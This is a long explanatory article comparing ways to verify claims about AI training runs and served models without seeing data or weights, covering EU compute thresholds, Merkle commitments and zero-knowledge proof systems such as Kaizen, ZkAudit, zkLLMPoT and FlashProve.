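# Checking AI Training Without Seeing Data or Weights: Zero-Knowledge Proofs, Trusted Hardware, Federated Learning and Audits Compared

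## The problem of checking a training run that stays secret

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it made a model. The checker may be a regulator, a treaty partner, an auditor or a paying customer. The training data and the finished model would help the checker most, but the developer usually will not hand them over, often for good reasons. Work on this problem draws on cryptography, chip security, distributed computing and the much older practice of sending in an inspector who has promised confidentiality.

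### What goes into a training run, and why developers hide it

A language model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to predict text. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with data cut into word fragments (tokens), code that defines the model's architecture and training procedure, and initial weights, which are normally random. The machines then repeat an update step many times. In each step, they run a batch of tokens through the model to get predictions (the forward pass), measure how wrong the predictions are, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The developer usually trains the resulting weights further on smaller datasets, and the final weights are the product.

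The largest model in Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion weights in 126 layers and had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts one copy of those weights at about 810 gigabytes and cites published estimates that a run of this class costs 60 to 120 million dollars.

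Those two figures largely explain the secrecy. Anyone who copies the 810 gigabytes gets the model without paying to train it. The data and code are also sensitive because a competitor could use them as a recipe, and the data may include personal or copyrighted text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines confidentiality as the protection of models, data and code from unauthorised access, and above all from theft. A verifier's promise offers only limited protection, because once an owner shares information, no technical barrier limits what the recipient does with it, though the law may still punish misuse. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem.

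### Rules that rest on the developer's own figures

The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders a reason to check a company's training run. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider (the Act's word for the developer or whoever markets the model) must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Some American states set higher thresholds. *Beyond FLOPs*, a legal overview by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lists 10^26 FLOP for both California and New York, and New York also requires a compute cost above 100 million dollars. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think training compute is a poor proxy for danger, partly because a developer can train a capable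 model with little compute by using another model's outputs. They may be right, but a regulator that uses a compute threshold still needs to know how much compute a training run used.

In the EU, providers count their own training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that demonstrates this. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers estimate their compute before the main run starts and report it to two significant figures. They may use any method that is accurate to within 30% in their own "best judgement". A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and end up above the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25. For that reason, the Commission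 expects providers to monitor their own actual usage.

The count also includes only some of the developer's compute. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute for testing the finished model, or for failed experiments whose results the developer discards, does not count. An outsider would need to know the company fairly intimately to tell these categories apart.

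Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines of up to 3% of global turnover, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Later that month it used its investigatory powers for the first time, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers can be fined for misleading answers, but this deters them only to the extent that someone can detect that an answer is misleading.

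The European Commission can go further and demand access, which under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) may extend to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access helps a great deal in determining what a model can do, but much less in determining how much computation went into it, because the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up the same 810 gigabytes whether training lasted a day or half a year.

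Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that enforcement relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify a training run yet. They are promoting their own design, but the Commission's guidelines support their claim about self-reporting. The enforcement gap is wider between states, since one government cannot fine another's laboratories for a misleading reply. Baker and colleagues expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust that others are limiting theirs.

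### Provers, verifiers and kinds of claim

In cryptographic terms, the prover is the party that makes a claim about a training run, usually the developer, and the verifier is the third party that checks the claim.

Either party may be semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest party follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn secrets from whatever it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by lying, swapping one file for another, or stopping halfway. Developers mostly worry that the verifier will learn too much, which even a semi-honest verifier can do. Regulators mostly worry that the developer will cheat, so a guarantee that assumes a semi-honest developer is of little use to them.

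A check needs two properties to address these two fears. Confidentiality means that the check does not reveal the prover's data, weights or code. Soundness means that a false claim can get past the verifier only with negligible probability, or at least with a probability the verifier knows in advance. For cryptographic proofs, this probability can be about one in 2^128, which is small enough to ignore, but other checks leave a chance of success that a determined cheat might accept.

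Claims also come in two kinds. A process claim is about how a model was made, such as which data or how much computation the developer used. An outcome claim is about the finished model, such as its score on a test. Baker and colleagues imagine verifying a process claim that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or an outcome claim that the model scores below Y on a risk evaluation. Checking an outcome claim requires the finished model and a test, while checking a process claim requires evidence about events that are already over, so much of the technical work tries to lock in that evidence during the run or before it starts.

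### Commitments and Merkle trees

The basic tool for showing that evidence hasn't changed is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a hash that looks completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

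A developer can publish the hash of a secret document today and reveal the document next year, and anyone can then confirm that it is the same document. The published hash is called a commitment. But if the document comes from a short list of candidates, such as the articles in last Tuesday's newspaper, anyone can hash every candidate and look for a match. The developer prevents this by attaching a long random number to the document before hashing and keeping that number secret too.

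A training set holds billions of documents, and one commitment per document would be unwieldy. A Merkle tree compresses them all into a single hash, the root. Take four documents d1 to d4 with random numbers r1 to r4, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

```
h1 = H(r1 ‖ d1)   h2 = H(r2 ‖ d2)   h3 = H(r3 ‖ d3)   h4 = H(r4 ‖ d4)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)                    h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
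root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The developer publishes only the root. If a verifier later asks for proof that d3 was in the set, the developer hands over d3, r3 and two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes r3 and d3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 and hashes the pair to get h34, then joins h12 with h34 and hashes that pair. If the result equals the published root, d3 was in the set. The verifier has seen no part of d1, d2 or d4, and the developer could not have substituted a different d3 after publishing the root without finding two inputs that share a hash.

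The proof grows by only one hash each time the number of documents doubles. For 15.6 billion documents, it takes 34 hashes, a little over a kilobyte.

The same method works for weights. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one hash before training starts, computed from the Merkle root of the dataset, the Merkle root of the initial weights, and a hash of the architecture and training specification. After that, the developer cannot secretly change any of the three.

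However, the root ties the developer only to one set of documents, and it isn't evidence that the machines trained on that set, or on that set alone. It also makes it much easier to show that a document is in the set than to show that one is absent. One path through the tree proves that d3 is in the set, but the verifier can't tell from that path whether the tree is larger and contains a fifth document.

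### One run and three claims

A single example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3 model, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every weight to process every token.

The usual estimate of training compute, which both the European Commission and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, use, is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from a multiplication and an addition per weight and token in the forward pass, and about twice as much work in the backward pass. Here that gives

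6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which routes each token through only a small part of its weights, the formula counts just the active weights. That can shrink the result enormously: Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. A dense model keeps the arithmetic simple.

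The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed per chip and the average utilisation. With 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second each and 50% utilisation, the example run would take about 54 days. A developer who wants to lie has to keep both sets of records consistent, which takes extra work but offers little protection because the developer holds both.

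The developer makes three claims:

- **(A)** The run used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **(B)** No document on a given list was in the training data.
- **(C)** The model now served to users is the one this run produced.

The limit in claim A, like the developer, is fictional, but it could represent a ceiling set by a treaty. Training this model on more than about 20.6 trillion tokens would make the claim false, so a verifier has to rule out about 5 trillion tokens of undeclared training. Even if the estimate were 30% too low, the total would be about 4.9 × 10^25, still under the limit.

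The list in claim B might come from a publisher with a copyright complaint, or from a biosecurity agency that wants certain papers kept out of training. Claims A and B depend on claim C, because if the developer serves some other model, both may be true and users still learn nothing about the system they are using. All three are process claims about a run that the developer has declared, and checking for undeclared runs is a separate problem.

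### Keeping data private and proving something about them

Keeping a training run private and proving claims about it are separate goals, but they are easy to confuse because the same tools come up in discussions of both. If the developer encrypts its data and weights perfectly, nobody learns whether A, B or C is true. If it publishes everything, a sceptic can check claim A by repeating the run, which takes another 54 days on 16,384 chips, but nothing is private any more. A regulator and a developer want a way to check the claims while keeping everything else private. Trask and colleagues illustrate this kind of check with a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about what is in it.

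Trask and colleagues split the problem into parts, of which four matter here. Input privacy means that others can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot infer the inputs from it. Input verification establishes where the inputs came from, like a signature on a letter, and output verification establishes that the processing was correct. They write that privacy "exists in tension with verification", because people usually come to trust a fact by looking at the information around it. For example, a doorman who checks a driver's licence for the holder's age also sees the holder's name and address.

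Claim B shows why output privacy needs separate attention. Suppose a method works flawlessly and reveals only whether a list of documents overlaps with the training data. A verifier who can submit unlimited single-document lists can still gradually work out which documents are in the training set. Someone therefore has to limit the queries, however good the cryptography is.

Trask and colleagues list federated learning and secure enclaves (isolated areas inside a processor) as tools for input privacy, but this does not establish whether either one proves anything to an outsider. The traditional alternative is a trusted inspector who sees everything, but then somebody must watch the inspector. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) expresses the hope that small actors could audit information they cannot access themselves.

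### Four approaches

In the cryptographic approach, the developer commits to its data and weights, then gives the verifier either a zero-knowledge proof or enough material to recheck selected parts of the computation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. With trusted hardware, the developer trains inside a protected part of the processor, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software loaded there. In federated learning, data holders keep their data on their own machines and send only model updates to a coordinator. In a manual audit, auditors whom both sides accept examine the records, data or model under a duty of confidentiality and report their conclusions to the verifier.

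## Zero-knowledge proofs that every training step was done as claimed

The strictest cryptographic check is a zero-knowledge proof of training, in which the developer proves that it carried out every arithmetic operation of the training run as claimed, without revealing the data or weights. In 2023, researchers built early versions for neural networks with about 10 million weights, and by 2026 they could prove single fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion. Proving the pretraining of a large language model is still far from feasible, because proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as computing it, and sometimes much longer.

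### What the developer proves

Garg, Policharla and five colleagues studied zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They wanted a model's owner to be able to prove that the training data have certain statistical properties, that the model was trained on those data, and that the same model answers customers' queries (Policharla, 2024, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*). A proof of training covers the second of these.

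Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write out the formal definition for one training algorithm, and it has the same form for any other. Let D be the dataset, M the finished model, Train a public training algorithm, and Com a commitment made with a secret random number (ρ or r). The developer publishes com_D and com_M and proves that it knows D, M, ρ and r such that

```
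com_D = Com(D; ρ)
com_M = Com(M; r)
M     = Train(D)
```

The proof must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest developer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness here means that anyone who produces an accepted proof must know a suitable D and M, except with negligible probability. Proving only that a suitable D exists would not be enough, because infinitely many files share any given hash and one that fits com_D almost certainly exists, even if nobody has ever seen it. Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that does not know the secrets but produces conversations that the verifier cannot tell apart from real ones. If such a program exists, the real conversation can't have contained anything useful about the secrets.

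The parties must specify Train completely, including the random numbers that training normally uses for the initial weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, M = Train(D) has no definite meaning. Once Train is specified, the verifier can calculate the run's FLOP from the architecture, the batch size and the number of steps. A proof of training would therefore settle claim A for the declared run. Claim C needs a further proof that links the answers users receive to com_M.

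### One training step as a list of equations

To use a proof system, the developer first has to turn the training program into equations that hold exactly when the program ran correctly.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts p = w·x from an input x. The weight is now 20. The training example has the input 3 and the correct answer 49, and the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weight, is 1/10. The model predicts 60, which is 11 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or 33. The step should lower the weight by 3.3, which rounds to 3, so the new weight is 17. With that weight the model would predict 51, which is closer to 49. In equations:

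```
p  = w·x                  60 = 20·3
e  = p − y                11 = 60 − 49
g  = e·x                  33 = 11·3
2g + 10 = 20·b + r        76 = 20·3 + 16     where 0 ≤ r < 20
w' = w − b                17 = 20 − 3
```

Proof systems do not offer division, so the fourth line uses a multiplication and a remainder instead. The developer supplies b and r, and the equation holds only if b is g/10 rounded to the nearest whole number. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) use this rounding in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* and found that it can improve a trained model's accuracy by up to 11% over dropping the remainder. Because learning rates are small, always rounding towards zero loses much of each update.

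The proof system does all of this in a finite field. It uses only the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is a prime, and results wrap around at q like hours on a clock. Real systems use primes between 31 and about 256 bits long, but q = 101 is enough here.

A dishonest developer can exploit the wrap-around by choosing, for example, b = 99 and r = 15. Then 20·99 + 15 = 1,995, which leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 101, so the fourth equation holds, and r is within its permitted range. The new weight is 20 − 99 = −79, which is the same as 22 modulo 101. The weight has moved in the wrong direction, but every equation is still satisfied. To prevent this, the proof must also show that b lies between 0 and 4, because 20·b + r then never reaches 101. (Negative gradients need a similar rule with a shifted range.) Melissaris and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can exploit this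 kind of overflow in machine-learning proofs generally, and they add range checks throughout the training computation to stop it.

The developer commits to the secret values in these equations, and the proof shows that the values satisfy every equation. A real training step has billions of them, too many to check one at a time.

### Checking matrix products with sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

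Take two secret lists, a = (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = (5, 6, 7, 8). The developer claims that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 70. Number the four positions in binary, as (s, t) = 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formula a(s, t) = 1 + 2s + t then gives the entries of the first list, and b(s, t) = 5 + 2s + t gives those of the second. Both formulas also have values when s and t are other numbers, so the verifier can test the lists at positions that don't exist in them. The protocol runs as follows (leaving out the reduction modulo a prime to keep the numbers readable):

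1. The developer adds up the products over t only and sends the result as a polynomial in s, g(s) = 17 + 28s + 8s². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The verifier picks a random value for s, say 10, and computes g(10) = 1,097. The developer sends the product of the two formulas at s = 10, which is h(t) = 525 + 46t + t². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 525 + 572 = 1,097.
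3. The verifier picks a random t, say 4, and computes h(4) = 725. The developer uses its commitments to prove that a(10, 4) = 25 and b(10, 4) = 29. The verifier checks that 25·29 = 725.

Suppose the developer had claimed 71. The true g adds up to 70, so the developer would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, and a random s from a field with about 2^255 elements will almost certainly be neither of them. The developer must then justify a false value in the next round, and eventually has to reconcile it with the commitments it made at the start.

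The protocol takes n rounds for a sum of 2^n terms, so a sum of 16,384 products takes 14 rounds. The verifier needs to do this only once per matrix product, because a random combination of rows and columns reduces the whole product to one such sum. The developer still has to go through all the data. It adds random masks to the polynomials so that they don't leak information, and it can derive the verifier's random choices from a hash of the earlier messages so that anyone can check the proof later.

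*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to many matrix products at once. It stacks products from different layers and training steps and proves them together, even though the training computed them one after another. The order doesn't matter for the proof because the developer has already committed to the values that pass between layers. For an 8-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, the paper reports less than a second of proving time per training step.

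### Looking up what addition and multiplication cannot express

Neural networks also contain functions that are awkward to write with additions and multiplications. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Developers usually handle such a function by publishing a table of all valid pairs of input and output, such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The developer then proves that every pair it used appears in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

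A common way to do this is called LogUp. The developer first merges each pair into a single number, using a random multiplier, and states under a commitment how often it used each row. Suppose it looked up the values 2, 2 and 5. The verifier picks a random number z, and the proof shows that

```
1/(z−2) + 1/(z−2) + 1/(z−5) = 2/(z−2) + 1/(z−5)
```

The left side comes from the network, and the right side comes from the table and the stated counts. If the developer used a value missing from the table, the left side would contain a fraction with no match on the right.

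Proofs that use lookup tables take longer to generate when the numbers need more precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. Proving took 47.5 seconds with numbers stored in units of 1/2^12 and 328 seconds with units of 1/2^15. Each extra bit of precision nearly doubled the proving time, while verification stayed at about 10 milliseconds.

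Sun and colleagues avoid a table of ReLU pairs by splitting each input into an absolute value and a sign bit. For an input of −7, these are 7 and 0. The input is recovered as 7·(2·0 − 1) = −7, and the ReLU output is 7·0 = 0. In the backward pass, the incoming gradient is multiplied by the same bit. The proof must also show that the sign bit is 0 or 1 and that the absolute value is in range, or the developer could choose other numbers that satisfy the same equations.

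### Kaizen and the folding of many proofs into one

With one proof per training step, the number of proofs sent to the verifier would grow with the length of the run. Recursion avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can prove that it carried out the check. The proof for step 2 then shows both that step 2 is correct given the weights committed after step 1 and that the checking program accepts the proof for step 1. A verifier who checks the last proof has therefore indirectly checked all of them.

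*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines sumcheck with this kind of recursion. After every iteration, the developer has a commitment to the current weights and a proof that covers the run so far, and so doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the dataset.

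This convenience requires a lot of computation from the developer. On VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, proving one iteration on 16 images took 15 minutes, 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs. At that rate, proving 100,000 iterations, or 32 passes over the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, would take about 2.9 years. A developer that has finished training knows all the intermediate weights, so it could prove different steps in parallel on more machines. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. The largest Llama 3 model has about 40,000 times as many weights as VGG-11.

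Verification can be much faster if the verifier lets a third party see the data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which an auditor repeats the training, and reports that the method takes 6 seconds per iteration on the VGG-11 task, 1/220 of the Kaizen figure available at the time.

Kaizen and zkDL both handle about 10 million weights, but their proving times per training step differ by a factor of several hundred or more. These times are not directly comparable, because the networks, batch sizes and hardware differ. Kaizen also does more than zkDL, since its proof stays the same size as the run gets longer.

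### ZkAudit and questions about committed data

A proof of training alone shows that a hidden model was trained on hidden data, but a publisher can't use it to check whether that data included its books. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore designed ZkAudit with two stages.

In the first stage, the developer publishes a commitment to each training example, sorted so that their order carries no information. A public source of randomness then determines the order in which training uses the examples, because a developer who chose the order might use it to manipulate the model. The developer trains the model, generates a proof for each batch, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

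In the second stage, anyone with a question sends the developer a function F of the data and the weights. The developer computes F privately and returns the answer with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in the first stage. For claim B, F could test whether any listed document occurs in the training data, and the verifier would learn only yes or no. A test for exact copies would miss a document with one changed comma, but a test for near copies takes more computation to prove.

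Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate, based on cloud computing prices, that an audit can cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. At those prices, audits could be practical for the small models that a bank or an online shop might use. The method keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture. It also doesn't protect against data poisoning, where someone tampers with the data before the developer commits to it.

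### Training with noise, decision trees and fine-tuning

Some claims concern a particular feature of training, such as differential privacy. In differentially private training, the developer clips each example's gradient to limit how much that example can change the weights, and adds random noise to each update, so that outsiders can't easily tell from the model whether a given person's record was in the data. The noise makes the model worse, so a developer might be tempted to skip it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a system called VeriDP that proves, step by step, that the developer clipped each example's gradient and added the declared noise. It has handled models with up to 11.2 million weights, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, and memory is the main limit. The guarantee holds only if the noise comes from a random seed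 that the developer could not choose.

Melissaris and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to XGBoost, a program that banks use to detect fraud. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their method checks the finished trees instead of repeating the training. It traces where every training example ends up in each tree and checks that every split was the best one available. The checks for different trees can run in parallel, even though the trees had to be built in sequence. On random forests, a simpler relative of XGBoost, the method was 3 to 6 times as fast as the closest earlier system. It helps that a finished tree contains all the decisions that went into building it, whereas a neural network's final weights contain no comparable record of the training steps.

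The work closest to commercial language models concerns fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small adapter for each one, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. According to Xia and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system proves one fine-tuning step in 122 to 249 seconds on a single data-centre GPU, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours, which a company might well accept for a model sold to hospitals. Checking a proof is slower than in Kaizen. Xia and colleagues found that it took 14% to 31% as long as proving.

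*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. It folds the step proofs into a certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes that can be checked in less than 200 milliseconds. These figures look much better than VeriLoRA's, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to say by how much. The developer also commits to the licence and source of its data, and the proof can enforce quotas on how much comes from each source.

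A proof of fine-tuning shows how the developer adapted existing weights, but it does not cover their original training, which accounts for nearly all the computation in claim A.

### Why proving costs so much

AI chips are fast because their circuits multiply low-precision numbers. Proofs need exact arithmetic on field elements, some 256 bits wide, and existing GPU provers barely use those fast circuits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value, and there are far more of these than weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

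Faster hardware will help, though perhaps by less than the reported speedups. Xia and colleagues timed six provers and found that no single operation dominates in all of them. In VeriLoRA, for example, proving values from the committed weights takes the most time for short texts, but its share shrinks as the texts get longer. A chip that makes one operation a hundred times faster may therefore barely reduce the total proving time. Only three of the twenty accelerator designs they reviewed had been tested on machine-learning models.

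The example pretraining run took 54 days on 16,384 chips. If proving it took a thousand times as much computation as the training, the proof would take about 148 years on the same machines. If the training cost 60 to 120 million dollars, the proof would cost 60 to 120 billion. The real factor is probably higher, because pretraining changes every weight at every step, whereas LoRA leaves most of the weights unchanged and the developer can reuse one commitment to them throughout. Policharla reports a factor of about 4,000 even for logistic regression on a 4-gigabyte dataset.

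A developer can avoid most of this work by proving only a random sample of the steps, or by proving something about the finished model instead of its training history, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

The equations above contain only whole numbers, but GPUs normally train models in floating point. A floating-point number has a few significant digits and an exponent, and the chip rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and the order can change with the chip or the software. Melissaris and colleagues point out that this variation leaves no unique record of the training for a verifier to check against.

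Proofs of training therefore use fixed point. The developer multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number, so with a scale of 1,000 it stores 0.5 as 500. Division needs care because rounding can make the result badly wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the example of softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the program computes them by dividing 500 and 1,000 by their sum, 1,500. The results round to 0 and 1. Multiplying 500 and 1,000 by the scale again before dividing gives 333 and 667, which represent the correct probabilities to three decimal places.

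Suppose the developer trains the example model on its GPUs in the usual way and afterwards proves a fixed-point version of the same run. The proof ends in a commitment to the fixed-point weights, but the developer serves the floating-point weights to users. The two sets of weights will differ because a small rounding difference in an early step affects all later ones, so the proof would be valid but would not apply to the model being served.

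The cleanest remedy is to train in fixed point from the beginning and serve that model. Accuracy seems to hold up in small cases. Fixed-point XGBoost came within 1% of the standard version, and Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. It is much less clear whether a developer could pretrain a frontier model this way without losing speed or quality.

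A proof could instead accept any floating-point result within a stated distance of the exact one. This gives the developer a little freedom at every step, so someone would have to show that a malicious developer can't push the errors in one direction over a million steps to steer training toward a different model. Alternatively, the equations could reproduce the chip's own rounding bit by bit, but this makes the proof take more computation and works only if the developer recorded the order of every sum.

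### What the verifier still has to trust

A verifier who checks a proof of training has to trust some mathematics and software, but doesn't have to trust the developer, its employees or its chips to have done the computation correctly.

Many of these systems are secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Commitments built from hash functions would probably remain secure. Xia and colleagues tested both kinds of commitment on one block of a language model and found that the hash-based proof was about seven times as large but faster to produce and check, although part of the difference comes from the two versions using different finite fields.

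A long run also needs a safety margin, because the chances of failure add up. If a cheater has a one in 2^128 chance of breaking each of 15.6 billion commitments, the chance of breaking at least one is about one in 2^94. This is still negligible, but weaker parameters might not leave as large a margin.

Some proof systems need a setup that produces public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. One version of ZkAudit takes its parameters from a public ceremony in which more than 75 participants each contributed randomness. The parameters are safe if at least one participant was honest and deleted their share. Two rival states could both take part in such a ceremony. zkDL and the other version of ZkAudit need no secret setup.

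I would expect mistakes in the code to cause more trouble than broken mathematics.

The equations have to match the training algorithm exactly. A missing range check like the one in the example above lets a false claim through, however strong the cryptography is. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proofs of training and inference, which shows that specialists overlook them too. A regulator would need its own experts, or others it trusts, to review the equations and the checking program.

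Reviewing the equations requires the developer to disclose the training setup they describe. In zkDL, both sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the optimisation algorithm, the learning rates and the number of steps. The data and weights stay secret, but a frontier developer may regard these details as nearly as valuable.

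## Zero-knowledge proofs about the finished model

If proving every training step is impractical, a developer can commit to the final weights and prove facts about those instead. The proof then covers only running the model, so the amount of computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. Researchers can already produce such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. However, these proofs support outcome claims, not process claims such as A and B.

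### The auditor picks the test after the developer commits

*zkLLMPoT* sets out an audit of this kind. The last three letters stand for "proof of training", although the method leaves training out of the proof. The auditor knows the model's architecture but not its weights. The audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor fixes the objective, a formula that turns the model's predictions into a single score, and the range of scores it will accept. The developer translates the architecture and the objective into equations.
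2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and commits to the score and to the intermediate results of each layer.
5. The developer proves that the committed weights produce this score on these sequences.
6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the range.

The default objective is the next-token loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. A lower loss is better. Other objectives compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure how well the model refuses harmful requests.

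The proof in step 5 uses sumcheck to work backwards through the network from a claim about the model's final output. At each layer, the protocol replaces the claim about the layer's output with one claim about its input and another about its weights. A layer's input is the output of the layer below, so the auditor can repeat this until it reaches the test sequences, which it knows. The auditor checks the claims about the weights against the commitment from step 2.

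The order of steps 2 and 3 prevents the developer from fitting the model to the test. Suppose the test has 100 questions, the model has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly, and the developer claims a score of at least 90. If the developer saw the questions before committing to the weights, it could briefly train the model on the answers and get all 100 right. The proof would be valid, but the score would mean very little. If the developer has to commit first, the model's chance of reaching 90 is about one in 40 billion.

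The auditor has to choose questions that the developer can't predict. If the questions come from a public benchmark, the developer can train on the whole benchmark before committing to a model. The auditor also needs new questions for the next version of the model. It should record failed attempts too, because otherwise a developer could commit to many models in turn and show the public only the one that passed.

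### What the zkLLMPoT timings include

*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The auditor needs less than half a second to check a proof. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer does this only once per model.

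These timings are for the covered operators, the main types of calculation in the forward pass. The researchers timed each type separately on synthetic numbers, using the dimensions of real models, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a real model, which would probably take longer.

The timings are also for a single sequence of 512 tokens, or about a page of text. At one proof per question, a 1,000-question test would take 11 to 16 hours to prove for one of the smaller models. Proving the training would take much longer, since Kaizen needs minutes to prove a single iteration on a far smaller network.

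### FlashProve and proofs of individual answers

In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a committed model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400.7 billion weights, of which 16.15 billion are active for any one token (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). An earlier system, zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

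Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the fullest set of measurements. The provider (the company that serves the model) first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

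Proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. At the heaviest load Anthropic tested, the factor was 94. Song points out that this comparison counts only the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the factor for a complete conversation would probably be lower.

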